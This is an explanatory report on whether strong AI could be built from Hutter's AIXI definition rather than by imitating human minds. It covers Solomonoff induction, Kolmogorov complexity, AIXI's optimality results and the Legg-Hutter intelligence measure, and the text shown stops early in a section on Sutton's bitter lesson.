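# Could strong AI come from a mathematical definition such as AIXI rather than from imitating human minds?

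## What the question asks

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. Its one-line formula combines a method of prediction, which uses every hypothesis that a computer program could express, with a rule for picking the action with the highest expected reward. The formula does not describe how people think. Most other routes to artificial intelligence draw on people in some way, whether through the wiring of the brain, a psychologist's theory of reasoning, or an enormous quantity of human writing. The question is whether a machine as capable as a person could come from a definition like Hutter's, and how likely that is compared with the routes that draw on people.

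AIXI is uncomputable, which means no program can work out exactly what the agent would do. An entry on the forum LessWrong concludes that AIXI therefore does not serve as a design for a real AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes it as "far from being a blueprint for a solution". Both statements are correct, but they don't settle the question, because a definition that nobody can run may still guide the design of a working program.

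In chess, the standard example, the minimax rule defines perfect play as choosing the move that leaves you best off if both sides play their best moves to the end of the game. No computer can search that far, so chess programs look some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) treat AIXI the same way in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They take it as a definition of the best behaviour given unlimited computation, and the engineer's work is to find substitutes for its parts that need less computation.

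The comparison with chess is a bit generous. In chess, a crude estimate such as counting the pieces already helps a program a great deal, and nothing guarantees that AIXI's parts have substitutes that are as good and as easy to compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, more cautiously compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a combustion engine. They write that the theory has so far not produced practical algorithms that scale. Hutter co-wrote the paper, so this concession comes from one of the theory's own proponents.

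Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses a thought experiment to explain why a definition is useful. If computing power were unlimited, perfect chess would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would not, because nobody has stated exactly what problem the computer should solve. Hutter offers AIXI as that missing statement. If it is a good one, the remaining questions are how close to AIXI a machine must come to be as able as a person, and how much computation that takes.

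### What "strong AI" means here

In this report, "strong AI" means a machine that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher John Searle used the same term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains. This report does not cover that claim.

The words "nearly all" mean that a machine can be far ahead of every human in some fields and still fall short of strong AI. Genewein and colleagues use a similar standard for what they call human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They note that AI has already proved a result about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program from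 one programming language to another in under two weeks. They list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses.

### Imitating human cognition

"Imitating the human mind" covers at least three different projects. People who argue about AIXI often slide from one to another.

One is to copy the brain's structure. No one has done this for a human, but Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did a simple version for the fruit fly. They took a wiring map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections and gave every neuron the same basic behaviour: it adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. They left one number free, the strength of a single connection's effect, and took the rest from the wiring map and earlier work. They did not train the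 model on what flies do, but for 101 of the 106 types of neuron tested in living flies, it correctly predicted whether activating that type would make the fly extend its feeding organ. The model's behaviour depended on the copied structure. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, a simulated taste of sugar activated the relevant motor neuron in 1 run out of 100, compared with every run with the true wiring.

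The startup Eon Systems has since announced that it connected an emulation of a fly brain of that size to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Emulating a human brain would be far harder. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method can yet record every spike of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's.

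A different approach is to program in a theory of human thought. The best-known examples are ACT-R and Soar, and *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the design they share. Each has a working memory for the present situation, a store of rules for what to do and a store of long-term facts. The system picks one internal action at a time, a step that takes about 50 milliseconds when researchers use it to model a person. Learning can add rules and facts but cannot change this structure. Researchers built ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour and Soar mainly to make capable agents, and these goals can conflict, as the two designs for working memory show. ACT-R limits working memory to a few fixed slots. Soar puts no limit on it, which makes complex agents easier to build but, as Laird admits, makes the system less likely to reproduce the way people manage short-term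 memory.

The remaining project is to train on human behaviour and text. A large language model is a neural network, a web of simple adjustable units. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes how the network trains on internet-scale collections of text, receiving a stretch of text and assigning a probability to each possible next word. Its developers do not give it a map of the brain or a theory of memory.

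These projects are separate. The fly model copies wiring and has learned nothing from behaviour. ACT-R follows a theory of human memory but has no map of anyone's neurons. Language models learn from human writing without such a theory or map. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model that learns from one person's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A faithful copy of the brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

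AIXI's formula contains no brain structure, no theory of human thought and no human text, but it doesn't restrict what the agent observes. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot controlled by AIXI and says that it would need a guiding teacher at first, because it would start with essentially no knowledge of the world and would run out of battery without help. Such an agent could also read books written by people. A machine whose design owes nothing to human minds can therefore still learn most of what it knows from people.

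### Three strengths of the claim

"Strong AI could come from a definition like AIXI" can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support another. This report refers to them throughout by the numbers below.

1. Strength 1, direct construction: someone starts from AIXI's formula, replaces the parts that no computer can run with affordable ones, and ends up with strong AI.
2. Strength 2, the same ideal by another road: engineers design a system on other grounds, and it reaches strong AI because it approximates the ideal that AIXI defines.
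3. Strength 3, no human data: some general method of prediction and optimisation, whether or not it resembles AIXI, reaches strong AI without learning from human text or behaviour.

Veness and colleagues made the best-known attempt at direct construction. They split AIXI into a part that predicts and a part that plans, and replaced each with a workable algorithm. Their program learned a few small games. This is far from strong AI, but it shows that the project makes sense.

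Strength 2 is the hardest to pin down, because it can become true by definition. Genewein and colleagues measure general intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Any system that improves at a wide enough range of tasks therefore moves closer to AIXI, whatever goes on inside it, so saying that it works because it approximates AIXI explains little. To make the claim informative, someone must show that the system predicts in something like AIXI's way and that its abilities depend on this. Genewein and colleagues suggest, as a candidate, that a huge network that learns to predict internet text may amount to a version of universal prediction with limited resources. They call the supporting arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and grant that the theory has not been the main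 driver of modern AI.

If a language model became strong AI, that might support strength 2, provided the explanation in terms of prediction held up. It would not support strength 3, because the model would have learned from a vast amount of human writing. A program that reached the same level purely by trial and error in simulated worlds would establish strength 3, even if its design had no useful connection to AIXI's formula. Strength 3 could also fail even if direct construction succeeded, because the program built from the formula might need human text among its observations.

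### The basic concepts

Hutter builds the whole theory of AIXI on a repeated interaction between an agent and its environment. For example, the environment could be a box with two levers, a lamp and a coin slot. At each step the agent pulls a lever, which is its action. The box then shows a red or green lamp, which is the observation, and pays out one coin or nothing, which is the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on everything that has happened so far, for instance "pull the lever that paid last time".

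Very different problems fit this framework. In chess, the actions are moves and the observations are the opponent's replies. The reward can be zero at every step until the end, then plus one for a win or minus one for a loss. Such rare rewards make learning hard, because the move that lost the game may have come thirty moves earlier.

The agent does not know how its box works, so it needs hypotheses, and in AIXI the hypotheses are programs. A program is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output. One possible program for the box is "Pay a coin whenever the left lever goes down." A slightly longer one is "Pay for the left lever on odd steps and the right lever on even steps." Program lengths can be compared fairly only if all the programs are in the same language, which a universal Turing machine supplies. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes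 symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal one can run any program, much as one laptop can run both a chess game and accounting software.

A question is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer, given enough time and memory. For example, a program can determine whether a number is prime by trying every smaller divisor above 1. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "loops". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. This matters for AIXI because its predictions depend on which programs reproduce the agent's experience so far. Some candidates run forever without producing the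 next output, and no general test can identify all of them. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep improving its guess at the right action but cannot in general tell when the guess has become correct.

The last idea is how to update probabilities on evidence. Say the agent has two hypotheses about the left lever and gives each a weight of one half. Under "always", the lever pays every time. Under "random", it pays on half of all pulls. The agent pulls it and gets a coin. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

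new weight = (old weight × probability of the observation under the hypothesis) ÷ (the sum of that product over all hypotheses)

For "always" the product is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and for "random" it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. A second coin moves them to 4/5 and 1/5. To forecast the next pull, the agent averages the two hypotheses' predictions by weight and gets a 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 90% chance of a coin. A single pull without a coin would permanently reduce the weight of "always" to zero.

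Beliefs of this kind also let the agent work out when exploring is worthwhile. Suppose the agent knows that the right lever pays on 80% of pulls. The left lever starts with a 75% chance of paying, so the right lever is better if the agent has only one pull. With ten pulls, always choosing the right lever brings 8 coins on average, while pulling the left lever until it first fails and then switching to the right brings about 8.7, because half the time the left lever turns out never to fail. Veness and colleagues point out that the agent needs no separate instruction to explore, since the expected reward already includes the value of information. AIXI makes the same calculation with every computable environment in place of two guesses about a lever.

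## How AIXI is defined and what has been proved about it

An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule needs a starting weight for each hypothesis. The two hypotheses about the lever each started with one half, but AIXI cannot use equal weights because it considers every computable environment, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one. Equal weights also depend on how someone lists the hypotheses. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) gives the example of a coin. If the list is "biased towards heads, biased towards tails, fair", the hypothesis that the coin is fair starts with a probability of one third. If the list is "biased, fair", it starts with one half, although both lists cover the same possibilities.

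AIXI gives more weight to simpler hypotheses instead, which requires a way to measure simplicity.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal Turing machine print x and stop. A million ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they contain no pattern and the program has to include the whole list. A short program can generate the digits of π, even though they look as random as coin flips. Legg estimates that this program is at least ten times as long as the one-line program that prints ones forever, but it is still tiny compared with a million digits.

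K(x) depends on the choice of machine. But any universal machine can run a translator for another machine's programs, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to K(x), whatever the data. That hardly matters for a large file, but it can matter a great deal for very short programs. A worse drawback is that K(x) is uncomputable, for the same reason that AIXI is, so researchers use compression programs to estimate it.

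### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, turned program length into a probability. Imagine writing a program for a universal Turing machine by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of producing one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves it. The universal prior probability that some data begin with x is the total for all the programs that would produce such data:

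M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

In the machine's language, no complete program is the beginning of another, so the total weight of all programs can't exceed one. Shorter programs get more weight, but a large number of slightly longer programs that predict sunshine can together outweigh one short program that predicts rain.

An agent's hypotheses are programs that also take its actions as input. Suppose only three such programs exist, and they are 3, 5 and 6 bits long. Their raw weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, which add up to 11/64. Dividing each weight by that total gives 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11. The agent then sees a green lamp where the 3-bit program predicted a red one. That program is eliminated, and the weights of the other two stay in a ratio of two to one.

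| Program length | Share at the start | Share after the green lamp | Action A pays | Action B pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 bits | 8/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 2/11 | 2/3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 bits | 1/11 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent must now choose between A and B. Action A has an expected reward of 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, and action B has an expected reward of 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3. The agent chooses B, even though the environment that rewards B is only half as likely as the other. AIXI weights the reward under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability, rather than acting as if the most probable one were true, so an unlikely hypothesis can change which action it chooses if enough reward depends on it.

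### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff used his prior only to predict data, not to choose actions. Given the data x so far, his method assigns probability M(x0)/M(x) to the next bit being 0, where x0 means x followed by a 0. It discards every program whose output disagrees with x and averages the predictions of the remaining programs by weight.

How well this works depends on the process that produces the data. Call its true probabilities μ, and suppose that a program can compute them. A forecaster who knew μ would give the true probability of each next bit. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the universal predictor's errors, measured against that ideal forecaster, have a fixed limit:

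expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The total is finite even though it covers infinitely many predictions. For a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits, it is at most about 347. Each prediction that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such misses is at most about 34,700.

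The proof relies on the prior including the program for μ among its hypotheses, with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). The universal predictor therefore gives any string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. Log-loss penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the universal predictor's total log-loss can never exceed the ideal forecaster's by more than K(μ) bits. By a general inequality, the expected squared errors add up to at most half of the expected gap measured in natural logarithms, and converting the gap from bits introduces the factor of ln 2.

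Hutter extended the result from probabilities to plain mistakes. If the ideal forecaster makes L mistakes on average, the universal predictor makes at most this many more:

2 ln 2 × K(μ) + 2 √(L × ln 2 × K(μ))

If the same 1,000-bit process is perfectly predictable once its rule is known, L is zero and the universal predictor makes at most about 1,386 mistakes in total. If the process is noisy and the ideal forecaster has made a million mistakes, the universal predictor has made at most about 54,000 more, or 5.4%. As the data grow, the excess becomes a smaller share of the total.

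These results are strong and need only three assumptions. The process must have computable probabilities, the predictor must have unlimited computing power, and the predictions must not affect what happens next. Legg's examples of processes that meet the last condition are the movement of the planets and the stock market, provided the predictor isn't rich enough to move prices. An agent doesn't meet this condition, because its actions affect what happens next.

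### Planning

Hutter explains what acting adds with a class of problems called function minimisation. The agent chooses inputs one at a time, sees a number for each, and tries to keep the numbers low. The inputs might be ways to build a car, and the numbers their costs. The inputs might also be paintings, with lower numbers for those a certain person likes more. The agent then has no formula to study and can learn only by showing the person more paintings.

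His smallest example has two inputs, 0 and 1. Each has a fixed value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The agent tries input 0 and gets a 2. If it tries input 0 again, it will get another 2, while input 1 has an average value of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. A program that minimises only the next value therefore chooses input 0 again. The comparison stays the same after each repeat, so the program chooses input 0 for ever and never tests whether input 1 has a lower value.

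An agent that minimises the total over several cycles has more to consider. Suppose it tries input 1 now and n cycles remain after the trial. The trial costs 2.5 on average. After it, the agent knows both values and can stay with the lower one, which is 1 if the trial gave a 1 and is otherwise 2. The average of 1, 2, 2 and 2 is 1.75. The expected totals are:

- try input 1 now: 2.5 + 1.75n
- stay with input 0: 2 + 2n

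The trial adds 0.5 to the total at once and subtracts 0.25 in each later cycle. With two cycles left after the trial, the total is 6 with or without it. With three left, the total is 7.75 if input 1 is tried and 8 if it isn't. Exploring therefore gives the lower, better total when more than two cycles remain after the trial.

This works only because the agent can see the result before it makes its next choice. If it had to commit to a list of inputs in advance, it would lose 2.5 on average each time it used input 1, and the best list would be all 0s. AIXI therefore plans by averaging over the percepts (each an observation together with a reward) that might follow an action, picking the best next action for each possible percept, and so on to the end of its life. Computer scientists call this expectimax. It resembles minimax in chess, except that an average over possible percepts replaces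 the opponent's best reply.

### The formula

If the agent knew the true probabilities μ of its environment, expectimax would give it the best possible policy. There was nothing new in this, as Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, readily says. His new step was to put the universal prior, which he writes ξ, in the place of the unknown μ. He called the resulting agent AIξ at first, which is where the name AIXI comes from. Hutter later wrote the simplest version in one line. In cycle k of a life of m cycles, the agent takes the action

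aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ means that the universal machine U, when it runs q on this sequence of actions, outputs exactly these observations and rewards. The sequence includes the agent's real past and one imagined future.
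- Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) adds up the weights of all the programs that pass this test, which gives the weight of that future.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the reward that the agent would collect in that future, from now until the last cycle.
- Each Σ(or) averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action for the situation the agent would then be in.
- arg max(aₖ) selects the first action of the best plan. The agent takes it, receives a real percept and works everything out again.

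Under this formula, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime, assuming that it will keep choosing actions this way. The expectation includes every program that fits AIXI's experience so far, and each additional bit in a program's length halves its weight. The weights do not add up to one, but dividing them all by their total would not change which action has the highest expected reward. The programs are deterministic, but AIXI can also handle noise, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

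The definition leaves open the universal machine, the lifetime m, and the sets of possible actions and percepts, which must be finite. Hutter considers the lifetime the only significant arbitrary choice. The usual alternative to a fixed lifetime is to discount future rewards, but this also limits how far ahead the agent looks. Legg and Hutter note in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that an agent with a discount of 5% per cycle looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and that for any such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

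AIXI can be defined even without rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to the agent's whole history, so the environment needs to produce only observations. A best policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have very little effect on its value.

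Hutter describes how AIXI might learn chess from a signal that comes only at the end of each game. At first it makes illegal moves and loses. If an illegal move ends the game at once, it quickly learns which moves are legal. Next it learns which positions lose and delays defeat as long as it can, still without knowing what winning is. Eventually it wins a game by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent is good. From then on it knows all the rules, and with unlimited computing power it can play perfectly. This account is plausible, but Hutter admits that it is informal.

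### What Hutter proved

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy under the universal prior, because its formula selects the policy with the highest value. Hutter compares it with the standard Bayesian solution for slot machines with unknown odds, which statisticians widely regard as optimal for the same reason. Anyone who accepts the prior therefore has to accept the policy. The other theorems are about how well AIXI does in the environment it is actually in, since a high average under the prior doesn't guarantee a high reward there.

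One of them extends part of Solomonoff's result to AIXI. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's forecasts of what will follow its actions become accurate as it gains experience. But this covers only the actions it takes. To choose well, it also needs accurate forecasts for the actions it doesn't take, and it may never gather the evidence for those. In the function example, the greedy program predicts the value of input 0 perfectly but learns nothing about input 1.

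AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proves this by contradiction in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. If such a policy existed, its weighted average reward would be higher than AIXI's, because every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition.

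He also proved a stronger version, which limits the trade-offs. If another policy gains reward in some environments, it loses at least as much in others once you multiply each gain and loss by the environment's weight. In the green lamp example, switching from B to A gains 0.3 in an environment with weight 2/3 and loses 0.9 in one with weight 1/3, so the weighted gain is 0.2 and the weighted loss is 0.3.

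Plain Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. A policy that picks A in that example is also Pareto optimal, because no other policy does as well in the 5-bit environment. Legg adds that the theorem does not rule out that all general agents, including AIXI, usually do badly.

The result about learning is more useful. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per cycle approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. He proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the agent that applies AIXI's method to that class, mixing its environments with positive weights and maximising expected reward. Hutter assumes that the true environment is in the class, but nothing else about its structure.

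The proof compares the two agents' shortfalls, meaning the reward each loses by not knowing the environment. In an environment with weight w, the mixture agent's shortfall is at most 1/w times the other policy's average shortfall over the class. If the other policy's shortfall per cycle goes to zero in every environment in the class, the average does too, and so does the mixture agent's shortfall per cycle. But the factor 1/w can be enormous. With universal weights it is about 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, so it exceeds a billion when K is 30.

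The theorem covers slot machines with unknown odds, classification, repeated games and sequence prediction. It also covers the large family of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any situation it has left, so no mistake is permanent. It does not cover AIXI itself, because AIXI mixes all computable environments and no policy is self-optimising for a class that large. Legg's thesis states the theorem correctly for the narrower mixtures but then loosely describes it as a result about AIXI. Hutter's later wording, that "a variant is self-optimizing", is accurate.

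In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no program could learn or solve tasks in significantly fewer cycles, but he presented this as a claim to be supported, not as a theorem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a related hope, that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, is false in general.

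Some agents related to AIXI do better on this point. AIXI models its environment and searches through possible futures, whereas most practical reinforcement learning programs directly learn how good each action is. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) built a universal agent, called AIQI, that also learns the value of actions directly. It uses universal induction to predict its future reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally acts at random. They proved that AIQI eventually performs within any chosen small margin of the best possible policy, assuming that its hypotheses include a correct account of the rewards that its own behaviour leads to. AIQI is no easier to compute exactly than AIXI, but it shows that a universal agent does not need to search through possible futures.

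### The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure

The measure of general intelligence that Genewein and colleagues use comes from Legg and Hutter, who began with a definition in words: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a number, the universal intelligence Υ of a policy π:

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

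Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The definition includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps V finite without discounting.

AIXI's top score follows directly from the definitions. Averaging an agent's results over environments with the weights 2^(−K(μ)) gives its expected reward under the universal prior, and AIXI, adjusted to this set of environments, is defined as the agent that maximises that reward. Calling AIXI the most intelligent possible agent therefore restates this definition, and is not independent evidence that either the agent or the measure is a good one.

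The measure is more informative about other agents. Legg describes an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns about eight times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and, as it should, scores higher.

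Some other rankings on the Legg-Hutter measure are odd. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, scores lower than a program that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…. This is because chess takes a much longer program to specify than those sequences do, so the measure gives it a tiny weight. Legg grants that this is counterintuitive and replies that any human who can play chess could also learn the trivial sequences. But he also suspects that people might not score especially highly, because much of the human brain specialises in the kinds of information our senses provide. Strong AI, in this report's sense, has to match people at what people do. A high Legg-Hutter score does not guarantee this, because an agent could raise its score considerably by improving at puzzles that don't matter to people.

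### What "optimal" does not guarantee

AIXI is optimal on average, but this does not guarantee that it will collect much reward in any single environment, do as well as an agent built for that environment, or ever find the best policy there. Optimality on average also sets no useful limit on how long learning will take.

The green lamp example shows this. AIXI chooses B, even though the odds are two to one that the 5-bit program is the real environment. In that case, AIXI earns nothing, while A would have earned 0.3.

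In a harsher example from Hutter, an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other to hell, where every later reward is 0, and there is no way back. An agent that knows the environment always chooses heaven. AIXI has to guess, and in one of the two possible versions of the environment it guesses wrong and never earns any reward. More intelligence would not help, because any policy that picks the right door in one version picks the wrong door in the other. No policy can therefore be self-optimising for all computable environments, so Hutter had to restrict his theorem to narrower classes.

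A player who reasons well can also do worse than one who reasons badly. In a game that Legg invented, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, a clever player is sure to keep saying yes. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes, so only a player who failed to notice the pattern survives. AIXI would presumably say yes and die, even though its choice was the best one given the evidence, which is the only sense in which AIXI is optimal.

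The remaining problem is how long AIXI can take to learn. Suppose that one of 1,024 buttons pays a reward each time the agent presses it. The location of that button takes only 10 bits to describe. An observer who watched someone else press it would learn the location from a single press. An agent that has to find it alone makes about 512 wrong presses on average, and no general method can do better. Each additional bit doubles the number of buttons to search. Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors grows in proportion to the complexity of the environment, but for an agent that has to act, the best general limit on errors grows as 2 to the power of the complexity. Hutter has in mind a lifetime of about 2^32, or 4.3 billion, cycles. If the button's location took 40 bits to describe, AIXI would probably reach the end of its lifetime before finding it.

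Hutter suggests that the relevant complexity is what remains once the agent has taken its experience into account. If a note on the panel reads "press number 700", the search ends almost immediately, and the limit on later mistakes becomes small. The information can come in any form, such as a manual, provided that the agent gets enough of it early on.

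## The case for starting from a mathematical definition

The formal approach tries to build strong AI from an exact definition of prediction and reward. Most of the case for it comes from a small group of researchers: Solomonoff, Hutter, Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The last three all worked at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory.

Hutter says, in what he admits is a caricature, that Solomonoff and a few others wanted to found AI on probability and learning from data, but researchers who preferred logic soon dominated the field. Schmidhuber (2010), in *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous*, adds that AI researchers neglected Solomonoff's theory because they associated it with needing too much computation. He thought computable versions were changing this. In his view, once we can describe the best way to predict the future, we should be able to build a machine that acts on such predictions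 to maximise its reward. As with AIXI, there is no guarantee that such a machine has a version that is practical to run.

### A definition of the goal

Hutter complains that AI researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, so they keep repeating the same arguments and cannot judge how much progress they have made. He points out that other fields advanced rapidly when someone gave an exact definition of a vague idea such as energy, temperature or infinity. If AIXI does the same for intelligence, building strong AI becomes a problem of approximating AIXI, which Hutter calls working top-down. Most AI researchers work bottom-up, improving existing algorithms and applying them to more problems, and he suggests that truly intelligent machines may arrive when the two approaches meet.

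The history supports the weaker conclusion that a definition can be useful without being necessary. Engineers ran steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits them, so a field can make a lot of progress before it has an exact theory.

AIXI is also hard to approximate. Legg shows that no computable program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any such program, we can construct a sequence whose next term is always the opposite of the program's prediction, and this sequence is computable because the program is. Restricting the task to sequences below some moderate complexity doesn't help much. The predictor must then be very complex itself, and beyond a certain level of complexity, no proof can show that a given program can predict all of them.

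Many of these problems disappear if the sequences also have to be quick to compute, so Legg concluded that researchers should aim to predict such sequences. He had no definition of the right class, and thought it more likely that someone would first discover a powerful prediction algorithm and then define the class by what the algorithm could predict.

### Many abilities from one formula

The next argument is that nobody needs to copy human abilities one at a time. AIXI's formula already includes some of them, and an agent that maximises reward should acquire the others because they help it to collect reward. Hutter goes through the abilities in two of his papers:

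| Ability | Where AIXI would get it | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The formula searches possible futures | Part of the definition |
| Learning from rewards | The formula updates on each reward | Part of the definition |
| Learning from a teacher's examples | Emerges from prediction | An informal argument |
| Logical reasoning | Emerges if it brings reward | Not proved |
| Creativity | Emerges if it brings reward | Not proved |
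| Vision and language | Learned from scratch | Solomonoff showed how his method could learn grammar from correct examples |

Hutter's argument about teachers is the most detailed. Suppose the agent has to learn a dictionary of 1,000 words, and each translation could be any of 1,024 foreign words. Each entry then holds 10 bits of information, and the whole dictionary holds 10,000 bits. If the agent only hears "right" or "wrong" after each guess, it gets at most one bit per guess, so it needs at least 10,000 guesses. In practice it needs far more, because nearly all its early guesses are wrong and it learns very little from a wrong guess.

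If a teacher shows the agent the word pairs instead, it can see the whole dictionary in 1,000 steps. It will learn the dictionary without any reward, because the shortest programs that predict the teacher's lessons have to contain the dictionary. Rewards then only need to teach the agent to answer a question by looking up the word, which takes a few bits. The agent learns from examples without being programmed to, because prediction and reward together make this worthwhile.

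Hutter points to other simple rules with complicated results to explain how one line could produce so much. Repeatedly squaring a number and adding a constant produces endlessly detailed pictures called fractals. In *Marcus Hutter*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he adds the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. Its rules are simple enough for a child, yet it can simulate any computer.

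These examples answer the objection that intelligence is too complicated to have a short definition, but they don't show that AIXI's definition produces intelligence. Another of Hutter's examples from the interview suggests why the formula can be so short. A short program can print every possible 500-page book, so the complete library contains almost no information, while a small selection of good books contains a great deal. Similarly, AIXI's formula covers every computable world and contains nothing specific to ours.

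In 2012 Hutter wrote that he had proved some of his claims about these abilities but that most still needed work. He had earlier suggested that familiar AI methods might appear inside the short programs that AIXI finds, but called this "pure speculation". He also thought a practical version might need neural networks to process its inputs and outputs, so even direct construction (strength 1) might borrow from other approaches.

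### Human thought as one solution among many

Legg argues that the brain appears to be a physical machine, and that if so it is certainly not the most intelligent machine possible. The brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer in 2008 used 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second and fire at most a few hundred times a second. Microchip wires at the time were about 20 times thinner, carried signals 4 million times faster and worked at 20 million times the frequency. Legg writes that machines already "carry more, fly higher, move faster and see further" than any animal, and asks why intelligence should be different.

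People often make this comparison with aeroplanes, arguing that they fly without flapping their wings, so a machine could think without copying the brain. Aeroplanes show that engineers can sometimes reproduce a natural ability with a different design and then surpass nature in height, speed and load. But no airliner can land on a twig or catch an insect in flight. Strong AI has to match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is more like matching everything that birds do in the air.

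Legg's hardware figures don't favour the formal approach over its rivals, because a copied brain would benefit from faster wires too. It is more relevant that evolution selects for spreading genes, which intelligence only sometimes helps with, so a search aimed directly at intelligence might produce it much faster. Legg proposes putting the definition to practical use by using the Legg-Hutter measure to guide artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly varies a population of programs and keeps the better ones. The programs would face trivial problems first and harder ones later, while still having to solve the easy ones. He did not know how well this would work.

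### The bitter lesson

A different argument comes from the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of more computing power win in the end, by a large margin. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. He gives four main examples:

- **Chess:** most researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search.
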